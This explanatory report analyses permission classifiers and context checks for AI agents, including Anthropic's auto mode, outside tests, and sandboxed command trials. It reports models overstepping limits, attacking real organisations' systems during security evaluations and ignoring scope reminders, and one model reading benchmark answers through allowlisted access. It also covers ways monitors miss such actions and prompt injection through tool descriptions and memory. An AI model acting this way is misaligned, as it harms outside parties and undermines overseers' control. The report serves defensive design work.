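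The classifier works in two passes. A fast filter first gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model rereads the same material and reasons before deciding.

The classifier's instructions treat only what the user asked for as authorised, so anything the agent chooses to add needs the user's approval. "Can we fix this?" is a question, so it doesn't authorise a change. A request to clean up branches (parallel copies of a project's code) doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

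Errico reads similar words more broadly, so "clean up my test data" can be enough to allow a deletion. His example is easier because the control already has information showing that the records belong to the user. Without that information, a broad reading allows more unwanted deletions, and a narrow one interrupts more users who wanted the deletion.

Anthropic also wants the classifier to judge a command's effect and not just its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier considers what the script does. Sending code or secrets outside now belongs to a category that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user wrote, much like AARM's forbidden actions. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

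Anthropic's classifier is normally given user messages and tool calls, but Anthropic also tested two other inputs. When the agent's explanations and its tools' results were added, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for either version, but the second result supports a central argument for using context, which is that a control without the user's request can catch more attacks only by blocking more legitimate work.

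### The March results

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Real calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
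| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the wrong blocks, but it also releases some actions that the first pass rightly stopped. This trade is worthwhile only if dangerous actions are rare enough. If a wrong block costs $50 and a missed overeager action costs $50,000, the second pass saves money as long as fewer than about 1 call in 1,300 is dangerous. If a wrong block costs only a $1 retry, that limit falls to roughly 1 in 64,000.

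The 17% comes from nine misses out of 52, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out every overeager action that nobody noticed, and those may be harder to catch. The 5.7% comes from a larger set, but its artificial attempts may not resemble real ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this with different instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

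### One wrong block in a long session

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a session can contain hundreds of calls. If each of 200 legitimate calls has a 0.4% chance of a wrong block, the chance of at least one is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 ≈ 0.55
```

So more than half of such sessions would include at least one wrong block. This estimate assumes that the errors are independent and that the rate applies to all 200 calls. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls included the file reads and edits that skip the classifier. With the first pass alone, the same session would have about 17 wrong blocks.

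When Claude Code's auto mode refuses a call, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. Ending the session at each refusal would make auto mode useless for long tasks. Anthropic writes that a wrong block typically leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decisions to the user, or stops if it is running without one.

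In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. If the block had ended the run, the user would also have lost the report.

This softening only helps if the agent has another way to do the task. If the classifier misjudges the only command that does the job, it will probably misjudge the next attempt too. Three wrong blocks in a row are therefore probably more common than the 1 in 16 million that independent errors would give for any given three calls. Agents under Sapien had the same trouble on AgentDojo, where most refusals did not lead to a permitted call. A legitimate run can also reach the total limit, since 5,000 classified calls would produce an average of 20 refusals from false positives alone.

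Actual sessions seem to involve fewer refusals than the 200-call example suggests. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. Even if all of those refusals were wrong, the 0.4% rate would produce that share with about 26 classified calls per session.

### Why asking people catches so little

Anthropic reported in March that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approve 97%. We would expect a high approval rate if nearly all the commands are safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do read some requests with care.

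*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and compares a control that asks a reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is primed to click "Approve", so the second control may let more attacks through even though it asks about more of the attacks.

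Approval prompts can also fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information; some reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

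In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of how people and auto mode respond to dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The published counts are enough to calculate how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

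| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The study doesn't show that developers would do as badly at work. The testers were in a test environment, where a careless approval couldn't damage their own project, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. Developers may also supervise in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study, hypothesizes that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary review its approval requests less closely. If so, their answers to approval prompts don't show everything they would notice. The published account also omits how often the testers and auto mode refused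 safe commands in the same sessions. The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to judge than the overeager actions in the March test.

Even with those reservations, the table calls into question the common advice to let a person decide doubtful cases. If auto mode had referred the 937 commands to the tester instead of blocking them, the tester would have approved 800. A person who received only one prompt in a session, with an explanation, might do better, but the tester did poorly even early on.

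The threshold calculation can include this weakness. Let `A` be the cost of asking and `h` the share of harmful calls that the person catches, and assume that the person approves every legitimate call. Asking then costs `A + p × (1 − h) × L`, which makes it the cheapest choice when:

```
A / (h × L)  <  p  <  (C − A) / (C + (1 − h) × L)
```

If a prompt costs $1, a wrong block $50 and a missed attack $50,000, asking a careful reviewer who catches 90% of harmful calls is the best choice when a call's chance of harm is between 0.002% and about 1%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, asking is best only between 0.015% and 0.11%. Above 0.11%, the control should block the call, because this reviewer would probably approve an attack.

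Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their mode, and the two groups may do different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so a mode's percentage would be lower if the safety systems flagged more of its harmless sessions.

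### What outside tests found

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. But even with all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

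*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers independent of Anthropic, describes a harder test. It used 128 requests for DevOps work (running and maintaining software systems), in which the agent had to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The requests ranged from an exact command to a hint that something "could use attention", and from one named target to a wide range of targets. Each setting also contained similar targets that the agent had no permission to touch, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name.

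The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each decision by auto mode with the list of permitted targets.

| Actions | Number | Dangerous ones missed | Legitimate ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Sent to the classifier | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 93 | 100% | 0% |

The overall miss rate is nearly five times Anthropic's 17%. Part of the gap comes from file edits, which account for 51 of the 115 misses. The test simulated the cluster and storage with files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting an object, it edited the file that listed them, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. On a real cluster, editing a local list would not normally cancel anyone's job. But unchecked edits do matter for firms that keep live systems'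 settings in project files, because an edit there can later change what runs in production.

Even without those edits, the classifier missed 70.3%, mostly because the test was built to be hard. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which an agent had overstepped its permissions. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and 142 of the 253 actions (56%) overstepped. They stress that the two rates describe different workloads and don't contradict each other. Neither rate is an estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday use.

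The two tests point to the same weakness, which is that the classifier doesn't see tool outputs. The agent learns who owns a job from a tool's output, so the classifier can't tell the user's own job from a colleague's. Anthropic gives "Cancel my job" as one example of a request where auto mode should block an action based on a guess, but auto mode let through 17 of 32 forbidden actions in the job-cancellation tasks.

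Auto mode missed 94.4% of the dangerous actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts more to the size of an operation than to who owns the target, though the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. In settings labelled as production, it missed 74.7% of dangerous actions instead of 88.1%, but wrongly blocked 34.8% of legitimate ones instead of 9.2%. A lower threshold for blocking is reasonable where a mistake would do serious damage, but here it improved safety only a little and stopped a lot of legitimate work.

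Some of the labels are debatable. In the widest requests, the user asks for "the stale jobs" without the word "my", yet the answer key permits only that user's jobs. A colleague might reasonably read the request more broadly. This ambiguity can't explain the high miss rate, because misses were more frequent for requests that named a single target.

Auto mode made little difference to how many whole tasks the agent completed safely, which was 38 of 128 with all checks off and 42 with auto mode on. With auto mode on, the agent did better at restarting services, with 19 safe completions instead of 14, and slightly worse at deleting stored files. The test used one model and reflects the classifier as of April 2026. A language model judged the actions, and its judgments matched a person's on 44 of the 50 actions they both checked.

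### Running a command before deciding

A control can also find out what a command does before it commits to the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which removes old build files and rebuilds a program. Instructions in a project file determine what it deletes, so the same command removes only the build folder in one project but the source code and its history in another.

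The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off and records its effects. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves the command, the container keeps the result and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

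On a set of 682 shell tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. In a second set, Wu and colleagues hid a harmful action inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins. Auto mode was among the six other systems, but the researchers ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, so the comparison doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

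This approach suits work whose effects stay inside the container. A legitimate command that needs to download something will fail while the network is off, unless the firm allows access to the sites it needs. A trial run would achieve little for the document assistant, because reading a secret and sending an email both involve outside systems. Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email.

The threshold for blocking an action can be higher if the action can be undone. If a restorable backup cuts the loss from a bad deletion from $50,000 to $200, a firm with a $50 cost per wrong block can raise its threshold from a 0.1% chance that the deletion is bad to a 20% chance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints for actions as well as for code, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether the user can undo the action.

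### From observing to blocking

Before turning on blocking, a firm can let every call go ahead, record which ones the control would have blocked, and have people review them. The firm can then estimate the control's false positive rate instead of guessing it. Errico recommends setting limits on drift in this way, by testing them on sequences known to be harmless or malicious and adjusting them as errors come in.

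The number of calls to observe depends on the false positive rate the firm can accept. If a control flags none of `n` legitimate calls, that rate is probably below `3/n`, at 95% confidence. The firm would need about 750 legitimate calls with no flags to be reasonably sure of a rate under 0.4%, and 3,000 for a rate under 0.1%. The calls should come from many different employees and tasks, because 3,000 calls for the same report would provide little evidence of how the control handles new requests.

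Many teams would first have to start keeping records. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

If no attack occurs during the weeks of observation, the firm has to plant test cases to learn whether the control misses attacks. Observation also doesn't show how the agent reacts to a refusal, because the control hasn't refused any calls. A trial with real blocks in a small group would show whether the agent recovers, gives up or starts looking for other credentials.

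The firm should forbid some actions from the first day. Publishing a password, for example, has no legitimate purpose for the document assistant, so a ban would block almost no honest work. The firm could at first only log reads of sales-db that follow the opening of an outside file, since the assistant does the same when preparing honest reports. If the review shows that a narrow rule rarely catches honest work, the firm can begin to refuse those calls and explain the reason to the assistant. It should ask the employee only when she has information the control lacks, such as which database she meant, and stop a run only when refusals keep failing or the assistant has already begun to send data out.

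Anthropic also introduced auto mode in stages, though the stages were based more on user group than on the severity of the response. It made auto mode the default for individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, but left it optional for enterprise and cloud customers so that administrators could review the change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the built-in starting mode on every plan with version 2.1.283, for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

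The stages also apply to later changes. When the firm gives the document assistant a new tool, it can first observe that tool's ordinary calls while keeping the existing blocks on passwords and outside email.

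## What if the context itself is wrong?

Every control relies on some facts about the context. For example, a rule may work only if a machine labeled "test" is a test machine and the person using an employee's login is that employee. If either is false, the rule can allow the wrong calls, however carefully the firm has tuned its thresholds.

### A test range open to the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Breaking in is routine work on a sealed network, and the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration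 had left the test environment of Anthropic's partner Irregular connected to the internet, and some of the machines the models attacked belonged to outsiders.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026. The table sets each model's stated view of its target against the facts.

| Model | What it took the target for | What the target was | What would have exposed the difference |
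|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that was part of the exercise | An uninvolved company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | A list of the machines in scope |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated software registry | PyPI, the public registry for Python software | A record of traffic leaving the test network |
| An internal research model | Machines in the exercise | Other organisations' machines | The ownership of the cloud account |
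| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines in the exercise | An outsider's machine | A list of the machines in scope |

The sentence in the prompt was no evidence that the network was sealed. Bayes' rule shows why:

```
odds that the network is open, after the evidence
    = odds before × P(evidence | open) / P(evidence | sealed)
```

When a test was supposed to be sealed, the prompt contains the sentence whether or not somebody has made a mistake with the network. Its probability is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds that the network is open. A better check is to send a request from the test network to a server the evaluators own elsewhere. A sealed network would almost never let the request through, so if it appeared in that server's log, it would show that the network is open. If it didn't appear, that would prove less, since another route might still be open. Anthropic writes that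 carefully validating all the internet access paths before the tests would have helped, as would monitoring the logs in real time.

The false assumption also affected the search for incidents. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It later found that this selection had left out some runs with access, including the one with the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

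Other laboratories also had incidents in evaluations run by the same supplier, Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta didn't name. The Information also reported that the model had altered that company's internal environment, which Meta hasn't confirmed. Irregular attributed the incident to the fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. Irregular had also run the environment for a third incident, which involved OpenAI's models. When the first disclosure came out, Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

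Checking the network before a test isn't always enough. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment with no direct internet access, then attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. A check at the start could have shown that the network was closed, so the evaluators also needed to watch the traffic during the test.

### Real targets and permitted targets

In July, Anthropic was fairly optimistic about the research model, which had stopped its attack when it realised that a machine was in an unrelated cloud account. The September analysis weakened that evidence. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped again in only about 5.5% of replays.

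Anthropic also withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because those claims relied on the models' own statements. In one test, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. The information was available, but the model interpreted it based on what it had been told and what it was already doing.

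Another experiment separated the question of whether a target is real from the question of whether the agent is allowed to act on it. Anthropic added different pieces of evidence to the record of the Opus 4.7 run and measured how often the model then acted against the outside company's system.

| Evidence added | Runs with any action against the system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
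| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

After the notice, most of the remaining actions only read data. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already recognised this and assumed the company was taking part. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it didn't.

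A control should also check the answers to the second pair of questions. Professional security testers, including Snowflake's, attack real systems with permission, so a check on whether the target is real would stop them as well. Their work is legitimate because a record from the system's owner names the target and the period of the test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks evaluators to state the scope in every prompt and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone misconfigures the network, the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies.

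But an instruction can become less effective during a long run. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of the scope inserted near the harmful actions. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 continued even after learning that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Correct information in the prompt is therefore no substitute for a network rule or a gate that the model can't change.

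A control outside the model can make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic later tested what Claude Code's auto mode would have done in the first three incidents. It would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run, but only 7% in the research model's run. Anthropic says the likely reason is that the research model's run looked like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier was instructed not to block intended exercise activity. Another of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's description of the environment.

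### A valid token in the wrong hands

A stolen identity can cause a control to give the wrong result, much as a false label can. In April 2026, the web application host Vercel disclosed that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems (Vercel, 2026). The intrusion began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The tool could act in its users' other applications using OAuth tokens, which an application receives when a user authorizes it to act on their behalf.

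The intruder used a stolen token to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then used that account to reach the employee's Vercel account and, from there, customers' environment variables. A system that checked only the token and the account would have accepted both as valid. The employee had also genuinely consented to give access to Context.ai, but not the intruder.

Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that Vercel wasn't a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up for a consumer product with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when it asked for permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have allowed. Context.ai has an interest in mentioning those settings, and Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss them. If the account is right, the application would have been missing from a list of Vercel's suppliers but should have been in Google Workspace's list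 of connected applications. Vercel now advises other companies' administrators to check for it there.

Context.ai also learned of the theft late. It found and stopped an intrusion in March, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate and informed one affected customer. Only in April did it learn, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens as well. Trend Micro dates the use of the employee's token to March. Anyone who looked in early April for a report of stolen tokens from Context.ai would have found nothing, even though the intruder already had the employee's token.

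Vercel let customers mark an environment variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading its value later. The intruder read variables without that mark. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive", but its advice to customers lists API keys, database credentials and signing keys among the values they may contain. The missing mark showed only that nobody had classified the variable as sensitive, so an alert system that set severity by the mark would have rated the theft of an unmarked database password as minor.

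The logs were still useful. Vercel searched its logs of network requests and variable reads and found a few more compromised accounts. It also found accounts with signs of a separate compromise that didn't seem to have started at Vercel. The company judged the attacker highly sophisticated partly because they worked quickly, although speed is a weaker sign now that employees' own agents can work quickly too.

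The document assistant has the same weakness. In run E, an intruder logs in as the employee from run A with a stolen login and asks for the same sales report. The assistant's role allows it to read sales-db, the employee is entitled to the data, and the task needs the data. A policy written from the request allows every step, because the intruder wrote the request. Keeping uploaded documents away from the policy-writing model doesn't help here.

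The firm needs evidence that doesn't come from the login itself. It could require the employee to confirm the request on a device the firm already knows, or use tokens that work only on the device that received them. Neither would stop an intruder who controls that device.

### Altered descriptions and false memories

Some context can be manipulated without a stolen login. A tool server supplies the descriptions of its own tools, and the server's supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can change them after the firm has approved the server. The document assistant would then choose tools based on false descriptions. These could also mislead a model that writes contextual policies, since Conseca and Sapien both give it the tools' documentation. A rule that lets an agent use any tool marked "read-only" also relies on whoever sets the mark to set it correctly.

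The firm can store a fingerprint of each description it has reviewed and suspend the tool when the text changes. This detects a changed description but not one that was misleading from the start. A tool can also change its behaviour while keeping the same description, so the firm still needs to limit what the tool can access.

Memory can carry a manipulation from one task to another. Suppose the assistant keeps notes, and a supplier's document leads it to record a false address for the firm's auditors. A week later, an employee asks the assistant to send the auditors a report. The second task involves no outside document, so a rule that looks for one would miss the problem. The note would also look like the firm's own information unless the software had saved its source with it. If the assistant combines several notes into a summary, the summary should be labeled with the least authoritative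 of their sources.

### Old records and familiar behaviour

Records go wrong without an attacker as well. An approved security test ends, or sales-db gets a more powerful password after the nightly inventory, as in the earlier example. The average error may be small. If a secret's access changes every 90 days on average and the inventory updates once a day, a lookup at a random moment uses information that is half a day old on average:

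```
chance of an outdated answer ≈ 0.5 / 90 ≈ 0.6%
```

This estimate holds only if the timing of lookups is unrelated to the timing of changes. An intruder who can change a record just after an update can act on the old answer for most of a day, so a live check matters most for production passwords.

An allowlist can be accurate and still permit the wrong thing. ComplexDiscovery describes a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in which a network allowlist permitted access to GitHub for package maintenance. The model instead used that access to copy the benchmark's files and read the answers.

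Wagner and Soto showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) that an intruder can disguise an attack as behaviour that a detector accepts as normal, so a baseline can also miss attacks. It still limits the intruder, because taking much more data than usual would stand out, but a single password read like the one in run B would not.

### Who can write the context

The decision should rest mainly on facts that neither the agent nor the text it reads can change. For each kind of context, the table lists who can usually change it and a record to compare it with.

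| Context | Who can change it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, web pages and tool results | Anyone who can get text to the agent | The user's request |
| The agent's explanation | The model, under the influence of everything it reads | The calls and their effects |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | The version the firm reviewed |
| The agent's memory | Earlier runs, including hijacked ones | The saved source of each note |
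| The user's request | The user, or someone with her login | Confirmation on a known device |
| Labels such as "test" or "non-sensitive" | Whoever sets up the resource | The actual network routes, access and contents |
| A baseline | Anyone whose activity becomes part of it | Current permissions and approved tasks |
| Permissions, ownership and audit logs | Administrators and the cloud provider | Change records in a separate account |

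The records in the last row are the best starting point for a decision, provided that the agent's role can't edit them. The other kinds are still useful, particularly as reasons for caution. Strange text in a supplier's document can justify blocking a call, but text in that document should never justify allowing one, even if it says the firm has approved the call. An attacker could still plant suspicious text to block legitimate work, which is usually less harmful than a stolen password, though perhaps not for a hospital or a payment system.

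A second record helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt and the evaluators' expectations came from the same mistaken belief about the network, which a network record could have contradicted. At Vercel, the employee's name in an audit log would have added nothing to the check on the login, because the log took the name from the same account. An answer from the employee could have revealed the mistake.

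Independent records also can't always confirm what an employee wants, because her request is often the only evidence of it. If she asks for a sales report, a control has to take her word that she wants one, while checking elsewhere that the request came from her and that she is allowed to see the figures.

### The cost of checking

Anthropic's response shows that verification can interrupt work for weeks. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations the day it found signs of internet access, and it reports that it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some were still paused at the end of August. Evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards should now verify the network before every evaluation and confirm that each challenge has a solution, since a model given an impossible task often looks for a way around it. More checks also produce more findings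 for people to judge. Anthropic's reviewers had earlier dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

Ignoring a label would make some legitimate work impossible. Anthropic says the cyber classifiers in its released products would have blocked the three incidents it tested them on. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, including many before the model had reached the internet, and one flag is enough to end a session. The same classifiers would also stop a properly sealed exercise, and Anthropic doesn't use them in cyber evaluations because they flag so much.

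For the document assistant, each extra lookup adds a little delay and another chance of a wrong refusal. Suppose a call needs five lookups, each with a 0.2% chance of failing or wrongly contradicting a legitimate call, and any such result leads to a refusal. If the errors are independent, then:

```
wrong refusals per call               = 1 − 0.998^5    ≈ 1%
at least one in 200 checked calls     = 1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 86%
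at least one in 10 checked calls      = 1 − 0.998^50   ≈ 10%
```

The firm can avoid most of these interruptions by running the full set of checks only on calls that read a secret, change permissions or send data outside the firm. It can use simpler checks for calls that open an internal document.

It also has to decide what happens when a lookup fails. If the inventory is unavailable on the last day of the quarter, yesterday's answer may be good enough for a password to a test database. For the production server, the assistant should wait until the control can confirm the current state, even if that delays the sales report.
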